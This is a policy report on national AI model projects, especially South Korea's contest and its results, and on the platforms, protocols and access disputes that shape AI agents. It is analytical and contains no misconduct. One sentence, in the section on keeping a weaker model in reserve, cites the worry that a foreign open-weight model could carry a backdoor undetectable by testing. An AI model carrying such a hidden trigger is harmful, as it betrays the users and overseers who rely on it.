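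Outsiders can check whether a company has followed a rule that models be trained from scratch. The same month, the head of another AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one. Upstage opened its training records to public inspection, and the accuser apologised. Russia loosened a similar rule when companies objected, but South Korea kept its rule even though that meant losing Naver, so "trained from scratch" is a stricter standard in South Korea than in Russia.

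### The August 2026 scores

After the January eliminations, the ministry admitted a new team, the start-up Motif Technologies, bringing the number in the second round to four. The ministry announced the results on 18 August. The Asia Business Daily (2026) lists the teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives the sizes of their models. The fourth column compares each score with 63, the highest score on the index that week.

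| Team and model | Parameters | Index score | Share of the best score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 | 75% | Out |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 | 59% | Through |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | 56% | Through |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | 49% | Through |

The leaders on 13 August were Anthropic's Claude Opus with 63 points, Fable 5 with 62 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with 61 (Money Today, *National Representative AI Second Selection*, 2026). A model would have needed 58 to 60 points to reach 95 per cent of those scores. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index, so a fair comparison uses models it scored in the same week.

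Parameter count was a poor guide to model quality. Among the three teams that advanced, the smallest model scored highest and the largest scored lowest. Motif's model outscored all three with less than half as many parameters as SK Telecom's or LG's. Forecasters can therefore learn very little from a parameter count that a government announces as an achievement.

Motif was eliminated because the index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points. A Korean government agency's tests, which cover Korean language, mathematics and safety among other things, counted for 15. Scores from ten outside experts counted for 35, and scores from users for 25. The ministry divided index scores by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index became 4 points in the contest.

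Han and Kim obtained Motif's full result, which totalled 65.8. Combined with the averages the ministry published for all four teams, it implies that the other three averaged about 70. Compared with their average, Motif scored nearly 3 points higher on the tests, more than 2 lower with the experts and almost 5 lower with the users, who were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public.

How the ministry converted index scores into points also mattered. If it had given the best team on the index the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished within about half a point of the other three's average and might well have advanced. Upstage advanced without coming first in any of the five categories for which the ministry named a leader (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

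The ministry defended the project by saying that it exists to produce models people will use. Upstage had connected its model to the Daum web portal and worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean maker of AI chips, which reduces the need for foreign hardware. SK Telecom's model was already running in large commercial services. Some academics also distrust the index. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) quotes Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, who would use a foreign index as a pass mark or give it at most 20 to 30 per cent of the points. He thinks that with a higher share, the national budget starts to serve a foreign leaderboard. The contest's 25 per cent weighting was within his range.

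Users' opinions help forecast whether a model could win a tenth of the home market, and Motif's low marks from users are a bad sign for it. The index matters more for forecasting whether a model could reach the rival grade. On the index, the ministry dropped the only team close to the leaders and kept three that scored half to three-fifths as high as the leaders.

The spending formula from the previous section gives a rough check on each team's lag in months, which can't be read directly from its score. The ministry budgeted about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent chips for each team in the third round, which by the formula puts a team about 15 months behind. Since the formula overstated the lag of the Chinese company Z.ai by a factor of two or more, a range of 8 to 15 months is more reasonable for August. Motif was probably near the lower end and LG near the upper end or beyond it. Counting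 the teams' own spending would shorten the estimate, but SK Telecom bought the chips for its first model with its own money and still scored only 35 with its second.

### From a contest to a frontier project

The gap embarrassed the ministry. At the August briefing the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said there was growing agreement that the state should stop dividing scarce chips among competitors and concentrate on a model comparable to frontier models. Nine days later the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether rules drawn up a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). His officials promised a "moving target" for the third round, meaning they would agree goals with the companies as the technology changed. Motif appealed its elimination, but the third round began in September with the other three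 teams.

By the end of September, Korean media were reporting that the ministry might cancel the final evaluation. Bae replied on Facebook that the contest would continue and that the country needed frontier AI as well. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, responded to the claim that the world had changed by saying that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began and that Korea lacked a strategy.

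When the ministry wrote its rules, the cost of frontier training was growing several-fold a year, and teams with a few hundred chips each could never have kept up. But the government learned from the contest, as it could not have from a plan, that three well-known companies with state support reached about half the leaders' score and a small newcomer reached three-quarters.

On 2 October Ryu announced a second, frontier project alongside the first. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, and take shares in return instead of giving grants. Companies would have to match the state's money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, divides the sum into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Each team in the old contest gets about 1,000 chips of an earlier type.

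Ryu called competing on equal terms with American companies unrealistic and said Korea could aim to come close to the top Chinese open models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He also called the 95 per cent target vague and said experts were helping to write a more concrete one. The new aim is lower than the old one but still high. Since the best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by three to seven months, a Korean model that matched them might just meet the six-month limit for the rival grade. It would still fail the grade's independence test, as Noetra's models would, because its successor would need more Nvidia chips.

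Who will build the model is still undecided. At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October, Bae said that the ministry had first meant to give the job to the contest's two finalists, but dropped the plan because giving each of them more than 10,000 chips would have looked like favouritism. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) also reports that Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the whole project at 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from companies, and feared that it would create a privileged monopoly and put pressure on firms to contribute.

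Sixteen trillion won is about $12 billion, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in three and a half months. Even if each Vera Rubin chip counts as ten H100s, the Korean cluster would have about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for a top-tier domestic model, covering chips, data and support for researchers (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). The ministry had said it would invite bids as soon as the money was approved. It plans to pick the contest's final two teams in mid-February 2027 and the recipients of the new investment at about the same time. A state bank must also review the investment, so finishing a model before the end of 2027 would be fast. SK Telecom's A.X K1 took four months, but the chips were already in place.

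### Who will use the Korean models

The "own product" grade depends on users at home, and the government's *AI for Everyone* scheme is more promising on this measure. It will offer all Koreans a general chatbot and agents for public services, running on domestic models. 서 (2026), in *내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, reports that the ministry chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT in August and proposed 250 billion won (about $185 million) for 2027. An official said this would pay for enough chips to serve ten million people a day.

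The ministry's figure of ten million is the chatbot's capacity, about a fifth of the population. If even half that many people used it every day, the domestic models would probably pass the ten per cent mark. But the state's chatbot is not compulsory, as WIPI was, and people can easily use ChatGPT instead. Kakao runs the country's dominant messaging app, which gives it a route to users that neither Upstage nor Motif has on its own.

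Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, warned after the budget vote that a public chatbot developed by the state could take customers from private companies. He wants public bodies to buy commercial Korean services instead, so that start-ups have a record of sales to show other buyers. Captive demand of this kind kept Astra Linux and GendBuntu alive. It would help a Korean company survive, but a few hundred thousand officials would not be enough to give it a tenth of the market.

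### France, India, the Emirates, Switzerland and Japan

The other national models are harder to compare because their developers release them at different times and choose their own tests. But if a model was behind the frontier at release, it falls at least another month behind every month, so its age gives a minimum lag. The lags below are for December 2026.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Trained from scratch | Chips | Lag | Grade |
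|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean models in the August round | August 2026 | 250–750 billion | Yes | Nvidia B200, among others | About 12–19 months | Adaptation |
| Mistral Large 4, France | October 2026 | 1 trillion | Presumably | Unknown | Over 3 months | Adaptation, perhaps own product |
| Sarvam 105B, India | February 2026 | 105 billion | Yes | Nvidia H100 | Over 10 months | Adaptation |
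| Falcon 180B, UAE | September 2023 | 180 billion | Yes | 4,096 Nvidia A100s | Over 3 years | Adaptation |
| K2 Think, UAE | September 2025 | 32 billion | No, built on Qwen 2.5 | Unknown | Over 15 months | Adaptation |
| Apertus, Switzerland | September 2025 | 70 billion | Yes | Nvidia GH200 | Over 2 years | Adaptation |
| LLM-jp-3, Japan | December 2024 | 172 billion | Yes | Rented Nvidia GPUs | About 2 years or more | Adaptation |

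"Adaptation" is as awkward a label for these models as it was for Windows Phone. Apertus and Sarvam 105B are original work, and their builders could train a successor if someone funded it, whereas a ministry that had modified a copy of Llama could not. The two models get the lower grade because few people use them.

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the only developer here that sells to customers worldwide. Consensus Drift calls it the closest thing to a frontier-class developer of open weights outside the United States and China. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better open-weight model, so Large 4 is more than three months behind the frontier. Most of Mistral's funding comes from private investors. ASML, the largest investor in its 2025 funding round, contributed €1.3 billion,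 far more than most of the public model budgets in this section.

Mistral has had less success supplying models for other governments to build on. Six national model projects, including Denmark's, Bulgaria's and Poland's, use its models, but Consensus Drift found no new one between February and the end of 2025, even though European politicians talked about AI sovereignty throughout the year. Morocco has since agreed to develop models with Mistral in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh. European governments that wanted more independence increasingly trained their own models, as Switzerland, Spain and the European Union did. Mistral could earn the "own product" grade if its assistant held a tenth of the French market, but confirming that would require published data on which assistants French people use.

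India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, first adapted a Mistral model and then, less than a year later, trained its own. The government's IndiaAI Mission supported the training with access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips and a subsidy of about 1 billion rupees ($11 million). At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen, a university consortium, presented its much smaller Param2. Both developers focus on Indian languages.

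The United Arab Emirates went the other way, despite having more money. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B from scratch in 2023, and it was briefly among the best open models in the world. Meta and the Chinese companies soon overtook it, and the institute's later Falcon models have been far smaller, with 34 billion parameters or fewer. In September 2025, the university MBZUAI and the technology group G42 released a flagship reasoning model, K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Emirates had announced Stargate UAE, a vast data centre project with American partners, a few months earlier. But the university has since trained its own base model, K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters.

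Japan has spread its funding more widely. Its trade ministry has subsidised computing for domestic developers since 2024 through its GENIAC programme, and the National Institute of Informatics used such support to train LLM-jp-3 from scratch. The developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, so other Japanese teams can learn from their mistakes. In late 2025 Japanese media reported a much larger plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a domestic model of around a trillion parameters. At roughly $1.3 billion a year, it would be comparable to Korea's new project but would run longer, and the cost of keeping up would multiply over that time. Noetra has chosen to focus on robots and industry, where Japanese manufacturers have data that American AI companies lack.

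### Where a model behind the frontier was good enough

Switzerland has the best-documented case of a model that was far behind the leaders and still useful. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on a public machine and released the weights, data and training methods in September 2025. Its larger version scored about the same on general language tests as Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from July 2024, so by December 2026 it was at least 29 months behind. The canton of Ticino trained Apertus further to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that this version translated them better than Llama Scout, a newer open-weight model from Meta.

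The comparison was with Scout because an office that can't send its documents to a foreign company's servers has to choose among models it can run itself. Ticino therefore couldn't use the Californian models that were several times better. Once an official needs to correct only a word or two per page of a translation, a better model saves little more time, and the task will be the same in 2028.

The case supports running models domestically more strongly than training them from scratch. Scout is not a strong competitor, and Ticino could probably have adapted Qwen or a Mistral model in the same way for the same purpose. By choosing Apertus, Ticino got a model with training data that anyone can inspect and a developer based in Switzerland and subject to Swiss law. Whether these advantages justify the cost of a national model is a political question. The operation grade is enough if the aim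 is only to keep confidential text in the country.

South Korea has a similar case in defence, where SK Telecom has supplied A.X K1 for military uses. An army has even stronger reasons than a canton to keep its data off foreign servers. The ministry's evaluators praised the model's usefulness but did not publish a test of it against a foreign open-weight model. Bae argued more generally in September that not every industry needs a huge frontier model, and that what each field needs depends on cost, speed, security and specialisation.

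CNAS has recorded a growing number of projects built on that idea, including a shipbuilding model in South Korea, a financial one in Taiwan, and a Turkish programme for health and finance. Their sponsors have data that no foreign laboratory can buy, and a shipyard can measure whether a model finds more faulty welds than its inspectors do. The argument fails where a user competes against someone with a better model. A bank that defends its network with a model a year behind the frontier may face attackers with a newer one. The same problem applies to national security, which the Korean ministry cited when it asked for its 10,000 chips.

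## Judging platforms for AI agents

When the US government cut off Fable 5 in June 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shipper's team was using it for nearly all its coding. Within hours the team had moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*, an essay from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, presents the episode as a warning about dependence, but the switch also suggests that a team can replace a model in less than a day.

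An agent is harder to replace because it works inside other companies' applications. An agent platform is the software that lets it do this and holds the user's permissions, connections and payment details. Operating systems also control what one program can do to another, so the record of challengers to Windows and Android may be a better guide to agent platforms than to models.

### What ties a user to an agent

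Meta released an agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser, a file system and a store of the user's logins. A second program, Sentinel, must approve anything the agent sends to the internet, and the user must approve purchases and outgoing mail. Users set Muse's access to each application, so they can let it read their mail but not send any.

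Setting those permissions again for a different agent might take an evening, so they create only weak lock-in. Connections to other services create stronger lock-in. Muse can link directly to Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify (Kitson, 2026, *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*). Companies will probably build such links first for the agents with the most users, which would bring back the applications barrier to entry.

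An agent also becomes more useful as it learns a user's habits and plans. Muse stores what it learns in files that the user can read and edit, and could in principle copy to a competitor. A platform that hid these files would be harder to leave.

Logins and payments probably tie users to a platform most tightly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced in September that people could sign in to other companies' products with their ChatGPT accounts. Someone who does this with ten products has to replace ten logins before closing the account. Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a new card number for every purchase and covers some purchases against damage or loss. A new national agent would need a payments partner willing to take on similar risks.

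Windows Phone could not run an app that nobody had written for it, but an agent can open an ordinary website and fill in the form as a person would. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that Muse does this when a shop offers no direct connection. The method works almost anywhere, but it is slow and unreliable. How well the record of past operating systems applies to agents therefore depends largely on whether websites let agents use them.

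### How large Dots and Muse are

OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each has its own computer in the cloud and runs on the GPT-6 Astra model. At first OpenAI offered them only on its more expensive plans because, it said, they needed a lot of computing power (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan. American Plus subscribers can also complete purchases inside ChatGPT, and a dot can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

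Muse's reach is easier to measure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to the broadcaster CNA. That is between 2 and 3 per cent of the two countries' population after six weeks, though the figure is for accounts rather than regular users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, by OpenAI's count, but only paying customers can have a dot.

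A platform's price may matter more to a national competitor than its current size. Muse is free for most uses, and *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. A government that offers its citizens a free agent would have to pay for the computing itself or find a similar source of income.

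The market is less settled outside North America. OpenAI needed two more months to get regulatory approval for Dots in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, and Meta gave no European date when it launched Muse. European developers therefore had only a very short head start over Dots.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a French company's agent to book a weekend in Porto. OpenAI advertises Dots for travel, among other jobs, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The French agent needs someone's cooperation at every step.

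| Step | What the agent needs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She speaks to her phone | Voice activation and permission to keep running | Google or Apple |
| The agent plans the trip | A model | The model's supplier, or its government |
| It checks her diary and email | Access to her accounts | Google, Microsoft or Apple |
| It compares flights and hotels | Their websites, or a direct connection | Airlines and booking sites |
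| It logs in to her airline account | Her password, and perhaps a code sent to her phone | The airline, or the company that runs the login |
| It pays | A card or a digital wallet | Her bank, the card network or the wallet's owner |
| It sends the plan to her sister | A messaging app | Meta, if the sister uses WhatsApp |

A French model running on French machines removes the risk in the second row and leaves the other six as they were.

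If a Muse user declines all the agent's payment methods, the agent sends the user to the shop's own website to pay. The French agent could do the same whenever a company turned it away. But if the woman has to log in, pay and write the message herself, the agent has done little more than a chatbot could.

### Apps that turned agents away

The ByteDance phone agent comes closest to a trial run of a national platform. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, previewed a ZTE phone with an assistant based on its chatbot Doubao. A system-level permission let the assistant read the screen and tap buttons in other apps, so it could compare prices across shopping apps and place an order.

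Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out or flagging their accounts. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered its existing security controls. ByteDance turned off the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. Alipay, the shopping app Taobao and several banks also resisted, and on 5 December ByteDance said it would restrict the assistant in financial apps and some games. ByteDance had to retreat within a week even though it had one of China's most popular chatbots, its own model and a phone maker willing to work with it.

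Amazon has fought outside agents for longer. It first tried to shut out several of OpenAI's programs by editing its robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file has no legal force and that outside agents threaten Amazon's advertising revenue. Amazon also sued Perplexity, an American AI company whose agent shopped in customers' accounts, and won an injunction in March 2026.

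An appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company is liable under the American anti-hacking law only if it entered the computer system itself. Perplexity's agent took screenshots on the customer's machine and sent them to Perplexity, which returned instructions. Only the customer's machine communicated with Amazon, so the judges held that the customer had entered Amazon's system. They left open whether a website could sue for breach of its terms of service.

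In September, Amazon asked Meta to keep its AI assistant, Muse, out of Amazon's store, and blocked Muse when Meta refused. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) says that Amazon relied on its conditions of use because it could no longer use the anti-hacking law.

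Manic may be overstating the law's demise. Muse and Dots run on their makers' cloud servers, and Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't go through the user's computer. A government that ran its citizens' agents in a national data centre would therefore face more legal risk, at least for American websites. An agent on the user's own phone carries less legal risk, but it needs Google's or Apple's permission to operate other apps.

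Meta has kept competitors out of its own app, WhatsApp, while Muse works inside it. From 15 January 2026, Meta's terms barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, which more than 50 million people had used there. Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy a few weeks before that date.

Some refusals come from security filters rather than rivalry. Automated programs now make 53 per cent of web requests, and an agent that types card details into a form looks like a fraudster's bot to a shop's filter. Meta can negotiate with the companies that run those filters, but a small national agent might not get a reply. Shops also lose few sales by refusing agents for now, since few people let agents do their shopping. Kitson expects the block on Muse to have little effect on Amazon's sales.

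### Open protocols and model routers

A common standard for connecting agents to applications is one way to reduce these refusals. Anthropic published the best-known standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which gives any connecting agent a list of available actions, such as "search flights", and the information each requires. The agent's model chooses an action, the agent sends the request, and the server returns the result. OpenAI now uses MCP so that a change in a connected app can start a task in ChatGPT.

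MCP helps small platforms because an airline can build one connection and offer it to every agent. But the airline still decides which agents may log in and what they may do.

Shopping has its own standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google introduced in January 2026. Its code is open, but Google is the dominant contributor. On Shopify, an agent needs approval from Shopify and then from each shop, which in practice favours the largest platforms, according to a developer quoted by PPC Land. In May, a survey of more than three million websites found only 26 with the protocol's files in place. Amazon joined the protocol's council in April and blocked Muse five months later, so a company's support for a standard is poor evidence that it will admit other companies' agents.

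Routers address a different refusal, in which a supplier denies access to its model. A router is software that sends each task to one or more of several models. According to Thoughtworks, Fugu, a router from the Japanese company Sakana AI, lets customers exclude particular models for privacy or legal reasons. Fugu's test results are competitive with those of frontier models, though Thoughtworks thinks it still has to prove itself in large regulated companies.

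If one supplier had withdrawn in June, a router could have sent the work to another model. An American order covering every model in the router's pool would have left it with no alternative, so the pool should include at least one open-weight model on machines that the operator controls. Thoughtworks notes that national models can fail too. A ministry with one domestic model and no substitute is protected from American orders, but it could still lose service in a power cut.

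### Agents built into the operating system

Huawei already owns an operating system, so it can skip the first row of the trip table. China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026) reports that HarmonyOS 7, which Huawei released to developers for testing in June, is rebuilt around agents, with the company's voice assistant, Xiaoyi, at the centre. No other company decides whether Xiaoyi may listen, stay running or use the phone's functions. Developers also have a reason to make their apps work with Xiaoyi, since it comes with HarmonyOS phones.

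Huawei is weaker in models. In June it released the weights of openPangu 2.0, whose largest version has 505 billion parameters. Yu Chengdong, who runs its device business, admitted that much of Huawei's computing power goes to other Chinese companies, leaving little for its own work. Huawei would also need Tencent's consent for Xiaoyi to operate WeChat.

A middle power could start from OpenHarmony, the open-source base of Huawei's HarmonyOS. TMTPOST's *Huawei Tries to Solve It by “Distilling” Itself* reports that Huawei has shared its AI coding tools for HarmonyOS with the OpenHarmony community. But Xiaoyi and Huawei's other services are not part of the open-source code, much as Google keeps the Play Store separate from Android. A country that used OpenHarmony would get a phone operating system but would still have to build the agent and win over app developers.

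Saudi Arabia has tried to build an agent into the computer without replacing everything beneath it. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced Humain One in October 2025 as an operating system that people control by telling it what they want instead of clicking on icons. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said Humain was already using it for its own payroll and personnel work.

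Payroll is a sensible place for Humain to begin. A company or ministry owns most of the applications its employees use, so few outsiders can refuse to let agents work with them. It can also require employees to use the platform, as the French Gendarmerie did with GendBuntu. These advantages don't extend to consumer tasks, such as booking a Saudi family's holiday. Humain also depends on American export licences for its most advanced chips.

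### Orders to phone makers

Governments can also make the phone makers cooperate. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Users will be able to wake a competing assistant by voice, as they do Google's, and let it act in other apps, according to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026). A second order requires Google to share anonymised search data. Google has until July 2027 to open Android and until January 2027 to share the data, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) puts both deadlines slightly earlier.

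Google warns that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses the phone's safety guardrails. The objection is self-serving but has some merit, because a thief could use the same permission that let ByteDance's assistant tap buttons in a banking app. The order may require a system for approving assistants, and whoever runs that system would gain a new power to reject them.

The order will probably benefit American companies first. ChatGPT is far better known in Europe than any European assistant, so OpenAI may gain the most if the order weakens Google's control of the phone. The order also binds only Google, so a bank or an airline can still block an agent that Android lets in.

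Japan got a similar result alone. Its smartphone competition law took full effect in December 2025, and Apple began letting iPhone users in Japan start a competing voice assistant with the phone's side button. Japan is a rich market that Apple would not want to leave, so a country with a tenth as many iPhone buyers would have a harder time getting the same change.

### Four things to check

For a national agent platform, a forecaster can ask who controls four things:

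- The device: can the agent wake, keep running and operate other apps without Google's or Apple's consent?
- The identity system: can it prove to a bank or tax office which person it is acting for?
- The payment system: can it pay through a network that no foreign company can switch off?
- The model: if the supplier withdrew it tonight, would the operator have another one on its own machines tomorrow?

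| | Device | Identity | Payments | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Samsung phones, but on Google's Android | State mobile ID, telecoms companies' PASS app | Kakao Pay, Naver Pay | Several, well behind the frontier |
| India | No | Aadhaar | UPI | Sarvam's, small |
| Brazil | No | gov.br | Pix | No large one |
| Russia | Aurora, for officials | Gosuslugi | Mir cards, Faster Payments System | Sber's and Yandex's |
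| European Union | No | National ID wallets, due by the end of 2026 | National networks, but Visa and Mastercard across borders | Mistral's |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Nafath | mada cards | ALLaM, in Arabic |

The device column is the weakest, even for South Korea. Since 2021, Russia has required sellers to preinstall Russian apps on new phones. This kind of rule gets an agent onto the phone but doesn't give it control over other apps.

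Middle powers are much stronger in identity and payments, which every agent needs, including foreign ones. India's central bank and commercial banks built the payment system UPI, which handles around 20 billion payments a month. In October 2025 the body that runs UPI began a pilot with OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay that lets people pay through UPI inside ChatGPT. The same month South Korea's Kakao put ChatGPT into its messaging app, KakaoTalk, and connected the chatbot to Kakao's maps and gift shop.

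These examples suggest that the owners of national assets tend to open them to the strongest agent available. Samsung made a similar choice when it kept Android on its main phones. A country that controls a payment network also may not control the apps people pay with. PhonePe, owned by the American retailer Walmart, and Google Pay together handle more than four-fifths of UPI payments.

Using these assets would cost a government less than building its own platform. The government could let any agent use the national ID and payment systems if users can take their permissions and history to another provider. A domestic agent would then have a fair chance of winning users later, even if Dots or Muse arrived first.

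Britain has another possible starting point. According to Thoughtworks, the start-up Cosine is designing a model called Lumen Sovereign with HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BT, among others, backed by £500 million of government money. The banks want a model they can run disconnected from the internet. But they could also refuse an agent when it tries to pay, so an agreement to accept one another's agents might help a British platform more than a higher benchmark score.

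A forecaster can test any such platform by giving its agent one ordinary task in each of the 25 services that people in the country use most, and counting how many it finishes without handing the work back to the user. The same tasks should then be run on Dots or Muse for comparison. The test needs repeating after a few months because scores can change quickly. ByteDance's phone would have scored well on 1 December 2025 and much worse a week later.

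## Making the forecast for each strategy

A government that wants to rely less on foreign AI has five main strategies. It can build a frontier model alone, keep a weaker national model in reserve, pool resources with other countries, align with one superpower, or buy access from several suppliers. Many governments combine them. The strategies are meant to achieve different grades of independence, so a forecast has to estimate how likely a country is to reach the grade it is aiming for.

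### Building a frontier model alone

A government acting alone can move quickly and has no partners who might leave. South Korea's parliament approved money for the frontier project two months after the science ministry announced it. The European Union announced its AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models, in February 2025 but did not invite bids until July 2026.

The main obstacle is cost. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates in his essay *The Moonshot* that a frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He says his numbers could be far off, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

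| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for coding, in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

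The largest item pays for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. South Korea's project would cost about $12 billion even by the opposition's higher figure, or 2.4 per cent of Leicht's total.

Leicht concludes that no single country could do it, partly because no middle power has deep enough capital markets. But money may be the smaller problem. In 2025 Germany's parliament approved a twelve-year, €500 billion infrastructure fund, so a rich country could probably borrow on this scale if it thought its survival depended on doing so.

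Chips are harder, because Washington could stop the sales. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the project's members would respond to an American chip cutoff by withholding the chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips that American companies need. One country has only a few such goods. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but it would face American retaliation on trade and defence by itself.

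A newcomer would also start with weaker AI tools. Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building competing ones. Leicht expects AI agents to make up most of the workforce at a leading developer by 2027. Agents like these would keep speeding up the leaders' research while the newcomer tried to catch up.

Leicht says readers can treat the essay as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, presents the project as Leicht's recommendation to a group of allied democracies, but Leicht predicts in the essay that "in the real world, none of this will happen".

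### Keeping a weaker model in reserve

A cheaper plan is to buy the best American models while they are available and keep a national one running in case they become unavailable. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes the best case for this. It reconsiders the taskforce's judgement that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money.

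The argument begins with fields such as defence, where a small disadvantage can be dangerous. A country can't count on American models there, because companies increasingly decide who may use their strongest systems and the US government can use access as a bargaining tool. According to press reports cited in the essay, the US Treasury secretary told the Japanese government during a visit to Tokyo that selected banks would get Mythos. Open-weight models are no safer in the long run, because their developers may stop releasing them and a Chinese model could contain a backdoor that no test would find. A state-backed laboratory would give a country a fallback and a stronger position in negotiating prices and access.

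The essay's historical example is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building an integrated steelworks because the country had no iron ore, little capital and a small home market. The government built it anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was calling the company, POSCO, the world's most efficient steel producer.

POSCO is a weaker precedent than it looks. Japanese reparations paid for much of the plant, and Japanese steelmakers taught the Koreans how to run it, whereas Anthropic is unlikely to train its competitors. Steelmaking also changed slowly enough for a newcomer to master it. Other governments have tried the same thing and failed. Nigeria, for example, began building the Ajaokuta steelworks around 1980 and has never produced steel there commercially.

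Leicht objects that a model a few months behind the leaders protects a country against the wrong danger. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, the country can't study or copy them and will fall far behind. If Washington doesn't, the country could have bought access instead. But the objection leaves out the most likely case, a partial or temporary restriction. The June cut-off lasted nineteen days, and a hospital or ministry could have kept working during it with a model a year out of date.

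In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on buying foreign AI, Leicht raises a second objection that is harder to answer. He worries that national champions fail slowly. Ministers who have spent a few hundred million on one will keep hearing that it is going well and may force companies to use it. He would give such developers limited support without protecting them from foreign competition.

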